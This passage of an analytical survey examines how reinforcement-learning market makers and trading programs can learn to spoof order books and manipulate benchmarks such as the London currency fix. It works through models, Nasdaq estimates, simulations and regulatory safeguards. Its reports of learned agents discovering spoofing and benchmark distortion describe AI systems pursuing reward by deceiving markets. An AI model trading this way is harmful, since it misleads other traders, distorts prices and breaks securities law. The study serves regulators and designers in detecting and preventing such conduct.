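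When the market maker in the earlier example holds shares in a sell-heavy book, the last condition makes buying attractive because buy orders fill more readily than sell orders. The third condition ensures that the market maker switches to selling once the book is buy-heavy, completing the sequence. The same reasoning applies in reverse to a market maker that is short in a buy-heavy book. In a neutral book, the theorem guarantees spoofing for either long or short positions but does not determine which.

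The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so spoofing can be optimal in a market that does not meet them. They also do not determine which values of α lead to spoofing, which requires solving the model. For a market maker that holds shares, the best action changes in a fixed order as α rises: small buy, large buy, large sell, small sell, and market order to sell. Some of these may never be optimal in a particular state. The market maker spoofs when α makes a large buy optimal now and a limit order to sell optimal at the next step.

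García Arenas strengthens the conditions. In his version, a large order may fail to tilt the book, provided that it makes the intended regime more likely. The fill probabilities on the favourable side of each heavy book, $p^a_{BH}$ and $p^b_{SH}$, must also be fairly close.

### Low aversion, high aversion and narrow spreads

As α approaches zero, inventory stops mattering and the market maker tries to earn half a spread as often as possible. If the two favourable fill probabilities are similar, its best strategy is to alternate between posting a large buy order in a sell-heavy book, which makes the book buy-heavy, and a large sell order, which makes it sell-heavy again. Each order takes advantage of the imbalance left by the previous one.

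For Cisco at five-second steps, this alternation would produce a fill on about 18.1% of steps. Given how often the book is in each regime, a market maker that posted only small orders, always on the side more likely to fill, would trade on about 13.7% of steps. Manipulation therefore raises its income from the spread by roughly a third.

The inventory penalty gives the market maker one of its two motives for spoofing, because it encourages it to sell. But the strategy persists when the penalty is close to zero, because the objective still rewards every fill and the market maker can make fills more likely by spoofing. A larger penalty discourages spoofing because a large buy order may add to a position that the market maker is already trying to reduce.

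With enough aversion, spoofing stops altogether. Cartea and colleagues prove that a market maker with shares will not spoof in regime $\omega$ if α exceeds

$$\bar\alpha = \frac{(p^b_\omega - p^a_\omega)\,\vartheta/2 + \vartheta/m}{p^a_\omega (2q-1) + p^b_\omega (2q+1)}$$

where $m$ is the smallest probability of moving from one regime to another, or of staying in the same one, when nobody posts a large order. A matching formula covers short positions. The limit falls as the position grows, so a value of α above the limits for a single share, long or short, rules out spoofing at every inventory other than zero.

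A narrower spread has the same effect on the strategy as a higher aversion. Every trading gain in the model is a multiple of $\vartheta$ and every penalty is a multiple of α. With fill probabilities held fixed, only the ratio of α to $\vartheta$ affects the strategy. If Cisco's spread were half a cent instead of one cent, the break-even α in the two-step example would fall from 0.053 to about 0.027 cents. As the spread approaches zero, spoofing disappears for any fixed α, because a limit order earns almost nothing and a market order costs almost nothing. A real change in the spread would probably change the fill probabilities too.

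### Nasdaq in April 2023

Cartea and colleagues checked the conditions against a month of order-book data for six Nasdaq stocks, leaving out the first and last fifteen minutes of each day. To estimate fill probabilities, they added hypothetical one-unit orders to the back of the queue at the best price and worked out whether later trades would have filled them. They did this for time steps of five seconds, one second and half a second.

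| Stock | Market orders to buy per second, sell-heavy book | Same, buy-heavy book | Chance that a sell order fills in 5 seconds, sell-heavy book | Same, buy-heavy book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.060 | 0.525 | 43.9% | 58.2% |
| Amazon | 0.067 | 0.447 | 41.6% | 56.7% |
| Cisco | 0.008 | 0.101 | 6.7% | 17.7% |
| Intel | 0.014 | 0.138 | 9.7% | 23.5% |
| Microsoft | 0.297 | 0.461 | 55.8% | 62.9% |
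| Tesla | 0.532 | 0.773 | 60.5% | 67.3% |

In every stock, market orders to buy arrive faster when the book is buy-heavy, almost nine times faster for Apple. For all six stocks and all three step lengths, sell orders are more likely to fill than buy orders in a buy-heavy book and less likely in a sell-heavy one. The ranking across the three regimes also holds, with one negligible exception. At one-second steps, Tesla's buy orders fill 26.60% of the time in a neutral book and 26.61% in a buy-heavy one.

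The evidence is weaker for Microsoft and Tesla than for the other stocks. Market orders to buy are smaller when the book is buy-heavy, but Cartea and colleagues conclude that they arrive often enough to more than make up for this. Multiplying their arrival rates by their average order sizes supports that conclusion for four stocks, but not for Microsoft or Tesla. In Microsoft, buyers take about 21 shares per second when the book is sell-heavy and fewer than 10 when it is buy-heavy, and Tesla shows the same reversal. Fill probabilities for these two stocks still move in the required direction, but by less. Microsoft at half-second steps also fails the condition that the two favourable fill probabilities be close, so García Arenas's stricter theorem does not apply there.

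For most of the stocks, the proof still works if a large order sometimes fails to tilt the book. The maximum failure rate is between 20% and 50%, depending on the stock, but only 4% to 20% for Cisco and Intel. Their books tend to stay in one regime for longer, so a buy-heavy book already has a good chance of remaining buy-heavy without a large order, and the order has to improve on that chance.

### Two market makers on the same book

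Cartea and colleagues then placed two market makers in the same simulated market. Market maker one has an α of 0.01 cents, and market maker two, which is more tolerant of inventory, has an α of 0.001 cents. Each observes the state of the book and its own inventory, but not the other's inventory. They do not compete for trades and affect each other only through the imbalance. A large order from either one shifts the imbalance for both, while large orders on opposite sides cancel out.

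In one set of simulations, each market maker used the strategy that would be best if it were alone. In another, both started from those strategies and continued Q-learning while trading in the same market. The researchers ran this learning process 1,000 times, each time until neither strategy had changed for 100,000 steps. The table shows the average number of spoofing sequences in 50 half-second steps, with market maker one's figure first.

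| Stock | Starting inventories | Strategies worked out alone | After learning together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0 and 0 | 30.7 and 32.8 | 21.3 and 32.1 |
| Amazon | 4 and 4 | 16.2 and 18.3 | 1.2 and 15.2 |
| Amazon | 4 and −4 | 22.1 and 18.3 | 1.1 and 14.4 |
| Cisco | 0 and 0 | 40.9 and 41.0 | 32.6 and 39.8 |
| Cisco | 4 and 4 | 9.4 and 8.7 | 0.0 and 14.9 |
| Cisco | 4 and −4 | 21.1 and 19.7 | 0.0 and 14.5 |

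When both start with inventory, market maker one almost gives up spoofing and trades on the tilts that market maker two creates. Neither posts large orders that offset the other's. Cartea and colleagues call this coordination, though the two market makers don't communicate or reach an agreement. Each adjusts to a market that contains the other. The effect depends on the length of the step, and at five-second steps, learning together barely changes the results for Amazon.

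Market maker one profits from false signals that it did not send, so a regulator looking for a trader who posts a large order and then profits on the other side would miss part of this pattern. It is doubtful that market maker one has manipulated anything, because it posts ordinary orders in response to the public order book, as honest traders do.

The paper also reports how often each market maker would spoof alone, but the columns of that comparison appear to be in the wrong order. At half-second steps in Amazon shares, for example, market maker one starts with four units and faces the same task in two of the columns, yet the paper gives 14.52 sequences in one and 17.37 in the other. The figures make sense if the first three belong to market maker one and the last three to market maker two. In that case, the more tolerant market maker spoofs more often when it starts from zero, 32.42 times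 against 27.03, as the theory predicts. Until somebody corrects the table, the paper's claims about whether a second market maker increases or reduces spoofing are unreliable.

### What the proof assumes about learning and the market

Cartea and colleagues assume that the algorithm finds an optimal strategy, so their theorem covers any algorithm that does. The spoofing therefore cannot be a quirk of one program or a failure of training. However, the proof does not show how easily a program would discover the strategy from experience.

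Their simulations do not settle that question either. The single market maker uses policy iteration, which calculates the best strategy from known probabilities, and those probabilities include the effect of a large order on the book. The Q-learning market makers experiment, but they begin with the values of a strategy that already spoofs. Unlike Byrd's Q-learning trader, every learner in the study starts with information that large orders tilt the book.

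A program could be slow to discover spoofing through live trading. In the two-step example, spoofing beats two attempts to sell by about 0.08 cents, while the value of the two shares rises or falls by two cents at every step. A program would need thousands of trials in that one state to detect the difference reliably. The researchers say that such experimentation is expensive and that market makers would normally do most of their training on a model beforehand. Whether the program learns to spoof would then depend on whether its designers had included the effect of large orders on other traders in that model.

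A more basic problem is that the fill probabilities are estimated from Nasdaq data, which show how quickly orders fill when the book is naturally buy-heavy. Some of that imbalance reflects real demand, which may also be what brings in buyers. A false order adds volume to the book but no demand, so sell orders may fill less often after it than the estimates suggest. The data include no experiment in which someone posted a large order, withdrew it, and measured what followed. The claim that the tilt lasts another step, which can be as long as five seconds, is also an assumption.

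If equal numbers of shares wait on both sides, making the book buy-heavy also takes an order bigger than the whole queue at the best bid. That queue is about 2,100 shares for Cisco and 3,400 for Intel, compared with about 115 for Microsoft. The market maker would post the entire order to help sell a single unit, while the model counts at most one unit of possible unwanted purchases. Market orders in Cisco average fewer than 200 shares, so most would trade with orders ahead of the market maker's in the queue, but a large seller could still leave it with hundreds or thousands of shares. García Arenas finds that manipulation can remain optimal when two units of the large order may fill, which is a useful check, but two units is far less than the market maker could end up buying.

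The model also leaves out the link between imbalance and future prices. Prices tend to fall after a book becomes sell-heavy, so a market maker that buys in such a book will often lose money on the purchase, and the model overstates the value of starting a spoof there. But García Arenas points out that if a false order temporarily moved the price in the market maker's favour, round trips would earn more and manipulation would become more common. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

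Finally, the other traders never learn from false orders, however many they see. Real traders might begin to ignore large orders that keep disappearing, which would shrink the differences in fill probabilities that make spoofing worthwhile. García Arenas acknowledges that these probabilities could change as others adapt, and that the process might or might not settle down. He suggests checking the conditions again with the new values. He also cites a theoretical model by the economists Basil Williams and Andrzej Skrzypacz in which spoofing continues even though other traders take it into account.

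Some of the other simplifications matter less. The main model runs forever, whereas many market makers close their positions before the end of the day. When Cartea and colleagues solved a version with only 30 steps, spoofing could still occur at every step, mostly when inventory was close to zero. García Arenas finds that manipulation can also arise when the share price has a trend and when the market maker can post orders at several prices.

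### Inventory penalties as a safeguard

Designers add inventory penalties to limit a market maker's losses when the price moves against a large position. Cartea and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, in a related problem, such a penalty is equivalent to caution about an unknown trend in the price. The penalty does not depend on how the market maker gets rid of its shares.

A high enough α stops spoofing, but the level that the proof requires is impractical as a safeguard. With the five-second estimates for Cisco, that level is about 32 cents, while the spread is one cent. A round trip earns one spread and incurs a penalty of α for every step that the position stays open. No limit order in Cisco has more than a 19% chance of filling in one step, so a position stays open for more than five steps on average. A market maker with no shares would therefore stop posting orders once α passed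 roughly 0.2 cents, and the proof guarantees protection only at a penalty about 160 times higher.

Spoofing may well stop far below 32 cents, since the limit is cautious, but a firm could find out only by solving the model for its own markets. It would have to solve the model again whenever spreads or fill probabilities changed. If it adjusted α in proportion to the spread, as it reasonably might to keep its market maker competitive, a narrower spread would no longer reduce spoofing.

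A moderate increase in inventory aversion could make the firm's legal position worse. In the Cisco calculations, a market maker with low aversion spoofs to complete round trips and is willing to have its large order filled. At a somewhat higher aversion, it still spoofs but prefers that the order not fill, which is much closer to the behaviour that US law describes.

In this model, removing the two large orders from the list of actions would work better than any penalty, because small orders do not affect the imbalance. The market maker would lose no honest trade, since a large order fills no more units than a small one. In real markets, large orders have legitimate uses, and several small orders together can unbalance the book as effectively as one large order. A limit on order size would therefore have to apply to the combined size of all the program's waiting orders.

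## Contracts and orders settled at a fixing price

The market maker in Cartea and colleagues' model profits from the shares it trades, but a trader with a benchmark-linked payoff can lose money on its trades and still profit overall. Zhang (2018), in *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets*, gives a hypothetical example from the natural gas market at the Houston Ship Channel. A trader holds futures contracts on 10 million MMBtu of gas (an MMBtu is a unit of energy). The contracts are cash-settled, so the holder receives money based on a benchmark price instead of gas. With gas at 3 dollars per MMBtu, the trader buys 2 million MMBtu of real gas and pushes the benchmark up to 5 dollars. The contracts then pay 20 million dollars more. Even if the trader bought all the gas at 5 dollars and later sold it at 3, it would lose only 4 million dollars on the gas.

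### When a losing trade pays

Suppose a trader holds contracts on $H$ units that pay the benchmark price, each unit it buys during the fixing raises the benchmark by $m$, and buying $q$ units and disposing of them later loses $cq^2$. The cost grows with the square because each extra unit worsens the price of the others. The net gain is

$$G(q) = Hmq - cq^2$$

The first unit adds $Hm$ to the value of the contracts and costs almost nothing, so the trader should keep buying until the next unit costs as much as it brings in. That happens where $Hm = 2cq$, which gives

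$$q^* = \frac{Hm}{2c}, \qquad G(q^*) = \frac{(Hm)^2}{4c}$$

With $H$ = 10,000, $m$ = 0.001 and $c$ = 0.01, the trader buys 500 units. The contracts gain 5,000 dollars, the trades lose 2,500, and the trader keeps 2,500.

In this version any holding, however small, makes some manipulation worthwhile. A cost of $s$ per unit, such as a fee or half the spread, changes that. The net gain becomes $Hmq - sq - cq^2$ and the best purchase is $(Hm - s)/2c$, which is positive only if $Hm$ exceeds $s$. Otherwise even the first unit loses money. With the same $m$ and $c$:

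| Contracts held ($H$) | Cost per unit ($s$) | Units bought | Gain on contracts | Loss on trades | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 500 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 20,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 300 | 3,000 | 2,100 | 900 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the per-unit cost, doubling the holding quadruples the gain. At least one simulated trader has learned to manipulate a benchmark to earn this kind of payoff.

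Verstein (2015), in *Benchmark Manipulation*, points out that benchmarks tend to be based on a small part of the market, about 2% for the leading currency benchmark. A trader can move the benchmark a lot at little cost by buying aggressively on the venue that counts towards it and selling on the others.

Zhang gives several reasons why it is difficult for a trader to build an enormous holding just before the fixing, even if larger holdings are much more profitable. The price of the contracts rises as the trader buys them, other people eventually refuse to sell, and a sudden large position followed by heavy trading is strong evidence of illegal intent.

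### Contracts that outgrow the underlying market

Contracts on a benchmark often cover far more of a good than the trades that set it. Zhang collected these examples:

| Benchmark | Trading behind the benchmark | Open contracts in some delivery months |
|---|---|---|
| Houston Ship Channel gas | about 1.4 million MMBtu a week | over 75 million MMBtu |
| Brent crude oil | about 75 million barrels a month | over 200 million barrels |
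| Feeder cattle | 10–20 million pounds a week | over 500 million pounds |

In Zhang's model, this mismatch can be harmless if enough traders compete in the underlying market. The model treats the fixing as a single-price auction among traders who already hold their contracts. Each extra unit is worth less to a trader than the last, because storage and capital cost money. Let $\kappa$ be the slope of a trader's own demand, meaning how many more units it would want if the price fell by a dollar. Let $d$ be the number of units the other traders would together give up if the price rose by a dollar.

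Buying $q$ units then raises the price by $q/d$, so $m = 1/d$. The trader overpays by $q/d$ on each unit and also ends up with gas or oil it has little use for, which makes $c = 1/d + 1/(2\kappa)$. Putting these into the earlier formula gives

$$q^* = \frac{Hm}{2c} = H\,\frac{\kappa}{d + 2\kappa}$$

In an auction with ten equal traders, $d$ settles at $8\kappa$, so a trader with contracts on 1,000 units buys 100 extra. Zhang generally approximates this extra purchase as the trader's contract holding multiplied by its capacity share, which is its own demand slope divided by the sum of everyone's. A trader with a small share uses up its own capacity to hold the good long before it can change what the others are willing to pay. If every trader's $\kappa$ were halved, the trader would still buy 100 extra units, but the price would move twice as far.

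Manipulation in opposite directions doesn't necessarily cancel out. Suppose a pipeline operator with a 20% capacity share gains from a lower price on 1,000 units, and ten speculators with 1% shares each gain from a higher price on 100. The operator sells about 200 units to push the price down, while the speculators together buy about 10. Zhang finds that producers and merchants in most farm and metal markets hold contracts that gain value when prices fall, so he expects those benchmarks to settle slightly too low. He also notes that US limits on speculators' positions exempt companies with commercial risks to hedge, which are the likelier manipulators in his model.

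To screen markets, Zhang proposes a manipulation index:

$$\frac{\text{contract volume} \times \text{largest capacity share}}{\text{underlying trading volume}}$$

Under further assumptions, the square of the index is an approximate upper limit on the fraction of the benchmark's variance that comes from manipulation. He estimates that the largest trader's capacity share is 8% in livestock, 14% in oil, 18% in natural gas and 37% in emissions permits. By this measure, manipulation becomes a serious concern when contracts reach about twelve times the underlying volume in livestock, and less than three times in emissions permits.

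These estimates are rough. Zhang had no data on the underlying markets, so he used the share of futures contracts held by the four largest traders on each side. He assumed that the number of contracts a trader holds is proportional to its capacity, and that the largest trader has half of the combined capacity of the top eight. He acknowledges that his finding about producers suggests the first assumption is wrong.

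Which contracts are counted matters even more. Chicago Booth, the business school that Zhang later joined, reports that he used 0.7 as a warning level in one version of the paper. Houston gas raised concern, but gold, cattle and Brent raised little. Yet cattle would score at least 2 if every open contract in the table were counted and the 8% share for livestock were used. Zhang argues that only contracts held by people who also trade the underlying good should count, because nobody else can move the benchmark. A regulator would therefore need to know who holds the contracts as well as how many there are.

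He had better data for gold, whose London price comes from an auction held twice a day. He estimated bidders' demand from 509 of these auctions between 2015 and 2018. He calculated that even if the bidders held contracts on five to ten times as much gold as the auction trades, manipulation would add variance equal to only 4–15% of the normal variance of price changes between auctions. He could see total bids in each round but not who made them, so the split between large and small bidders is partly an assumption.

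### Orders at the London currency fix

A trader can also acquire a benchmark-linked payoff through ordinary business with clients. The main currency benchmark is the WM/Reuters rate, which is set at 4 p.m. in London and was originally an average of prices over 60 seconds. Many index funds are measured against this rate, so they place fix orders, which ask banks to exchange currency at whatever the rate turns out to be. If a bank agrees to buy 100 units of a currency from a fund at the fix, it gains when the fix is low, and it has 100 units to sell.

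In *Banging the close*, Saakvitne (2016) works out how a bank would sell them to make the most profit. Time is divided into $T$ periods, with the fix in the last one. Selling $x_t$ units in a period lowers the price by $\eta x_t$ in that period only, and the currency's fair value moves at random with no trend. If $X$ is the size of the order, the bank's expected profit before fees is

$$\eta\, x_T X - \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t^2$$

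The first term is what the bank saves by paying the fund a lower price, and the second is the cost of pushing down the price of its own sales. The best schedule is to sell $X/2T$ in every period before the fix and the rest, slightly over half the order, at the fix. Here are three ways to sell 100 units over ten periods when $\eta$ is 0.01:

| Schedule | Sold before the fix | Sold at the fix | Fix below fair value by | Expected profit |
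|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 90 | 10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Most profitable | 45 | 55 | 0.55 | 22.50 |
| All at the fix | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 0 |

The bank earns nothing on units it sells at the fix, because it pays the fund the same price. All its profit comes from the 45 units it sold earlier for 0.50 more. A firm that trained a program to execute fix orders and rewarded it for the profit on them would reward this schedule, even if the program held no other contracts.

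Regulators found that traders at several large banks had used private chat rooms, with names such as "The Cartel" and "The Bandits' Club", to tell each other about clients' orders and plan their trading around the fix. According to Saakvitne, this went on for at least five years. In November 2014, British and US regulators fined five banks about 3.1 billion dollars in total, and in May 2015 five banks pleaded guilty to US criminal charges.

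Evans (2017), in *Forex Trading and the WMR Fix*, compared a decade of prices in 21 currencies with a model of competitive trading. Prices around the fix were far more volatile than the model predicted and tended to reverse afterwards. This is consistent with banks manipulating the fix, but large legitimate orders could produce a similar pattern.

### Execution or manipulation

A distorted fix is poor evidence of manipulation on its own. In the table above, the bank that sells everything at the fix distorts it most, yet it makes no profit and takes no risk, because it receives exactly what it owes the fund. Currency traders defended their behaviour as risk management, and Saakvitne's model partly supports them. In the model, a risk-averse bank sells more at the fix, because every unit it sells earlier exposes it to a change in the price. Saakvitne concludes that manipulation and risk management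 may be hard to tell apart in real data.

He also doubts that a single bank trading this way does much harm. In his model, the fund knows what the bank will do, and competition forces the bank to hand its expected profit to the fund. In the example, the fund receives 22.50 for placing the order. The fund still ends up 32.50 worse off than if it had sold at fair value, but its result matches the benchmark exactly, which some fund managers care about more. Saakvitne accepts that the practice creates an artificial price, which is the usual definition of manipulation, and that regulators have often punished it. But he thinks it may not make markets less liquid, since predictable selling at the fix should attract buyers.

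Saakvitne is more critical of banks that share clients' orders. In a version of his model with two banks and two periods, each bank learns the other's order and then trades in its own interest. A bank with no order earns as much as the bank with one, by selling early alongside it and buying back at the depressed fix. For two similar banks, he concludes that sharing is profitable if the correlation between their orders is above 1/8.

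That conclusion rests on a flawed comparison, because the model calculates the profit of a bank that keeps its orders private as if the other bank were not trading. Suppose each bank has 12 units to sell. If they keep their orders private, each sells 3 early and 9 at the fix, and their combined sales earn each bank $36\eta$. If they share information, each sells 4 early and 8 at the fix and earns $32\eta$. Sharing can still help a bank whose order is small, but the model does not establish that it raises both banks' profits on average. The chat rooms are better evidence that traders expected to gain from sharing.

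Zhang's rewritten paper, *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets* (2021), proposes a test that does not depend on chat messages. The test is whether the trades would have made sense for a trader who held no contracts. Such a trader would have had no reason to buy 2 million MMBtu of unwanted gas. The test could be useful for a learning program because its owner can retrain it without the contracts and compare its trades.

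The test works less well for fix orders. Without the promise to pay the fix price, a bank that ignored risk would spread its sales evenly, so the test would flag both the profitable schedule and the harmless one of selling everything at the fix. It helps to also ask whether the bank would trade the same way if its orders could not move the price. A cautious bank would still sell at the fix to avoid risk, but the profitable schedule would bring in nothing and leave the bank exposed on the 45 units it sold early.

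### Choosing the benchmark formula

Saakvitne would rather change the fix than police how banks trade around it. In his model, lengthening the window is very effective. If the window lasts $w$ minutes of a trading day of $T$ minutes, a bank sells a fraction $1/2 + w/2T$ of the order inside it. That is still only a little more than half, but the bank now spreads it over $w$ minutes, so the average distortion is

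$$\frac{\eta X}{w}\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{w}{2T}\right)$$

In a 500-minute day, lengthening the window from one minute to five cuts the distortion by about 80%, and lengthening it to fifteen cuts it by about 93%. But the model leaves out permanent price impact. If sales lower the price permanently, spreading them over a longer window removes less of the distortion.

Ito and Yamada (2017), in *Did the Reform Fix the London Fix Problem?*, studied trading at the London fix after a 2015 reform that followed the scandal. The spike in trading volume during the window disappeared, but the unusual price movements persisted, and the banks' more passive trading made prices predictable in a new way.

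Once the window is set, the administrator still has to decide how much each trade should count. Duffie and Dworczak (2014), in *Robust Benchmark Design*, look for the formula that gives the most accurate estimate of an asset's true value when some traders gain from distorting it. They consider benchmarks of the form

$$\hat{Y} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f(s_i)\, X_i$$

where $X_i$ is the price of trade $i$, $s_i$ is its size, and $f$ sets its weight. The weight can depend on a trade's size but not on its price or on who made it. The estimate must be right on average, traders do not collude, and the administrator cannot fine or pay anyone. To manipulate, a trader has to buy above the true value or sell below it, so a larger trade costs more.

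A benchmark formula should give small trades almost no weight. Suppose honest traders make two trades at 50 dollars, one of 100 units and one of 500, and a manipulator wants to raise the benchmark. If the formula were a simple average of trade prices, the manipulator could make a hundred one-unit trades at 51 dollars, lose 100 dollars, and raise the benchmark from 50 to 50.98 dollars.

Very large trades should not dominate the benchmark either, because the traders with the most to gain from manipulation are the ones willing to make such trades. Duffie and Dworczak find that the best weight in their examples rises with trade size up to a threshold and is roughly constant after that. Suppose the threshold is 500 units and the manipulator buys 2,000 at 51 dollars, losing 2,000 dollars. The capped weights give a benchmark of 50.45 dollars, compared with 50.77 under the volume-weighted average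 price.

The cap works only if the administrator can tell when several trades are parts of one purchase. If the manipulator splits its purchase into four trades of 500, each gets full weight and the capped benchmark also rises to 50.77. Weighting trades in proportion to their size removes any advantage from splitting. Duffie and Dworczak prove that when the administrator cannot detect or deter splitting, the volume-weighted average price is the best formula of this kind.

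"Best" here means most accurate overall, and the formula can still leave some manipulation profitable. Duffie and Dworczak show that even if a formula could keep every trader honest, it might be less accurate than one that tolerates some manipulation, because it could give too little weight to informative trades. When traders' outside gains are large enough compared with the number and size of trades, no formula in the family prevents manipulation. Duffie and Dworczak also assume that traders don't collude, so their analysis doesn't cover the collusion at the London fix. They leave out formulas in which a trade's weight depends on the prices, such as the median. Other researchers argue that a median would weaken the incentive to manipulate, but its effect on accuracy in this setting is unknown.

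An administrator that knows more about the market may be able to improve on volume weights. For a benchmark that combines prices from several locations, Zhang would limit manipulation by weighting each price by the square of the total demand slope there, divided by the manipulator's own slope. If two gas hubs have the same total slope, but the manipulator has 10% of the capacity at one and 50% at the other, the first should count five times as much, even if less gas changed hands there that week. His calculation assumes that buying at one hub does not affect prices at the other, which would rarely be true of neighbouring gas markets.

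Zhang applies his model to the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility that the Chicago Board Options Exchange computes from the prices of S&P 500 options, including some that rarely trade. The model predicts that, under the exchange's formula, manipulation could add about 22 times as much variance to the index as real changes in volatility do. His alternative formula cuts the variance from manipulation by a factor of 140 but keeps only 68.8% of the index's sensitivity to real changes.

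## A deep-learning trader with a benchmark-linked portfolio

The algebra in the previous section shows what a trader with benchmark contracts should do if it already understands the market. Shearer and colleagues tested the same incentive in a simulated limit order book, where one trader holds contracts on the average trading price. Their 2019 manipulator follows a rule the researchers wrote by hand. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) added manipulators that learned their strategies through deep reinforcement learning.

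In a simulation, researchers can separate manipulation from honest trading by running the same traders with and without manipulation and comparing the results. They cannot do this with real prices, such as those Evans studied around the London fix.

### Eleven traders and one security

Ten background traders and one manipulator trade a single security for 10,000 time steps. The security has an underlying value $r_t$ that nobody observes exactly:

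$$r_t = \max\{0,\; 0.05 \times 100{,}000 + 0.95\, r_{t-1} + u_t\}$$

At each step, the underlying value moves 5% of the way back to its long-run mean of 100,000 and receives a random shock $u_t$. Each trader arrives at random, about once every 200 steps. It then cancels its old order, receives a noisy reading of the underlying value, and places a limit order for one unit, to buy or sell with equal probability. No trader may hold or be short more than ten units.

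Traders would have no reason to trade if they all valued the security equally, so each trader has a list of private values, which are amounts added to or subtracted from the worth of each unit. These values come from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 2,236, and each additional unit is worth less to the trader than the one before.

The benchmark is the volume-weighted average price of all trades in the session. Shearer and colleagues chose it because Duffie and Dworczak had found it to be a robust formula. Since every trade is for one unit, the benchmark equals the simple average of trade prices, so the experiment cannot test whether volume weighting helps against a trader that splits its orders. The benchmark window lasts the whole session, so the manipulator has no time to prepare beforehand and no need to sell what it bought afterwards.

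The manipulator's contracts pay the benchmark on 40 units. It gains from a higher benchmark in half of the settings ($\psi = 40$) and from a lower one in the other half ($\psi = -40$). Any units it still holds at the end are counted at the final underlying value plus its private values, not at the last market price, so a large inventory gives it no paper gain from pushing up the price just before the end. Only the contracts give the manipulator a reason to trade at a distorted price.

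Shearer and colleagues used three versions of the market:

| Market | Typical shock to the value per step | Typical error in a trader's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Low shock, high noise | 316 | 31,623 |
| Medium shock, medium noise | 707 | 1,000 |
| High shock, low noise | 1,000 | 32 |

These versions are less different than they look. Traders care about the value at the end of the session, which they forecast as

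$$\hat{r}_t = \left(1 - 0.95^{T-t}\right) \times 100{,}000 + 0.95^{T-t}\, \tilde{r}_t$$

where $\tilde{r}_t$ is a trader's estimate of the current value. With 100 steps left, the current estimate gets a weight of only 0.6%. For the first 99% of the session, all the traders therefore expect a final value very close to 100,000, however good or bad their readings are. Similar results in all three markets are weaker evidence of robustness than three truly different markets would provide.

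### Zero-intelligence traders

The background traders are zero-intelligence traders, which the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder described in 1993. Each one calculates what a unit is worth to it, picks a random profit margin, and places an order that would earn that margin. These traders do not plan or learn.

Suppose a trader expects a final value of 100,000 and has a private value of 2,000 for the next unit, so the unit is worth 102,000 to it. If it draws a margin of 600 from the permitted range of 0 to 1,000, it bids 101,400. Each trader also has a threshold, which is the smallest fraction of its margin it will accept to trade with an order that is already waiting. With a threshold of 0.8, the trader will accept 480 of the 600, so it buys from any seller asking 101,520 or less. With a threshold of 0.1, it would pay up to 101,940.

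Wang and Wellman's *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* contrasts zero-intelligence traders with heuristic belief learners, which use the order book to predict prices. The zero-intelligence traders in the benchmark market look at the best waiting order to decide whether to accept it, but it never changes their estimate of the security's value. A false order therefore cannot mislead them about that value, so the manipulator has to move the benchmark mainly by making real trades at bad prices.

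### A fixed offset to every order

The hand-built manipulator calculates a price as a zero-intelligence trader would and then shifts it:

$$p^{\text{manipulator}} = p^{\text{ZI}} + s(\psi)\,\varepsilon$$

Here $s(\psi)$ is +1 if the manipulator gains from a higher benchmark and −1 if it gains from a lower one. The offset $\varepsilon$ is the size of the shift.

Suppose a manipulator profits from a higher benchmark, uses an offset of 2,500, and values the next unit at 100,000. With a margin of 600, an ordinary trader would bid 99,400. The manipulator adds the offset and bids 101,900, which is 1,900 more than the unit is worth to it. If it has to sell, it asks 103,100 rather than 100,600 and will often find no buyer. It therefore tends to buy at high prices and finish with a long position.

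For example, suppose the other traders make 20 trades at an average of 100,000, and the manipulator adds five purchases at 101,500. The benchmark rises to 100,300, and the contracts gain 40 × 300 = 12,000. If the units are worth 100,000 each to the manipulator, it has overpaid by 5 × 1,500 = 7,500 and makes a net gain of 4,500.

In general, if the manipulator makes $k$ purchases at $\delta$ above the average and there are $N$ trades altogether, it gains

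$$\frac{40\,k\,\delta}{N} - k\,\delta$$

This is positive only when $N$ is less than 40. The purchases are profitable if the contracts cover more units than the whole market trades during the session. The formula leaves out some effects. For example, when the manipulator takes the cheapest offers, later buyers may have to pay more, which would raise the benchmark further.

It also leaves out the declining private values, which limit how much the manipulator buys. The private value of a tenth unit averages about −4,200, which more than cancels an offset of 2,500, so even a shifted bid for that unit is usually below 100,000.

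### Strategies chosen by simulation

The researchers left open whether the manipulator would manipulate. They gave it a choice of five offsets (0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000) and gave the background traders five acceptance thresholds between 0.1 and 1. They used empirical game-theoretic analysis, which looks for an equilibrium using simulated payoffs instead of equations. Here, an equilibrium is a set of choices in which no trader would earn more on average if it alone switched to another strategy on its list.

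The search works like this:

1. Simulate the market for a few combinations of strategies and record the average payoffs.
2. Find a combination that is stable among the strategies tried so far.
3. Check whether any trader would gain by switching to an untried strategy. If so, add that strategy and repeat.

Private values and price shocks make single sessions very noisy, so Shearer and colleagues ran at least 50,000 simulations for each combination they examined. They also used a shortcut called deviation-preserving reduction. When one background trader considers switching strategies, the other nine act as three blocks of three, and everyone in a block uses the same strategy. This reduces the number of ways the nine can divide themselves among five strategies from 715 to 35. The shortcut has given good approximations in other games, but an equilibrium of the reduced game may not be an exact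 equilibrium of the full one.

Every market setting had an equilibrium in which the manipulator chose an offset of 2,500. It could have chosen zero and been an ordinary trader, so this is evidence that the contracts make manipulation worthwhile. It also passed up an offset of 5,000, so paying more for units evidently stops being worthwhile at some point. Because it had so few options to choose from, the best offset could be well above or below 2,500.

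As in the 2015 grid model of spoofing, the manipulator receives a ready-made way to distort prices. Here it is already set to push prices in the profitable direction, and the manipulator decides only how strongly to apply it.

### Why total surplus rises while the market loses

Shearer and colleagues measure each trader's gain as its surplus. Market surplus is cash from trading plus the final value of the units held. The manipulator's total surplus also includes $\psi\beta_T$, the value of its contracts. Background traders have no contracts, so their total surplus equals their market surplus.

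The researchers show the amounts in charts and describe the directions in words. Compared with the market without manipulation:

- the manipulator's market surplus falls, but its total surplus rises
- the background traders' combined surplus rises
- the market surplus of all eleven traders together falls
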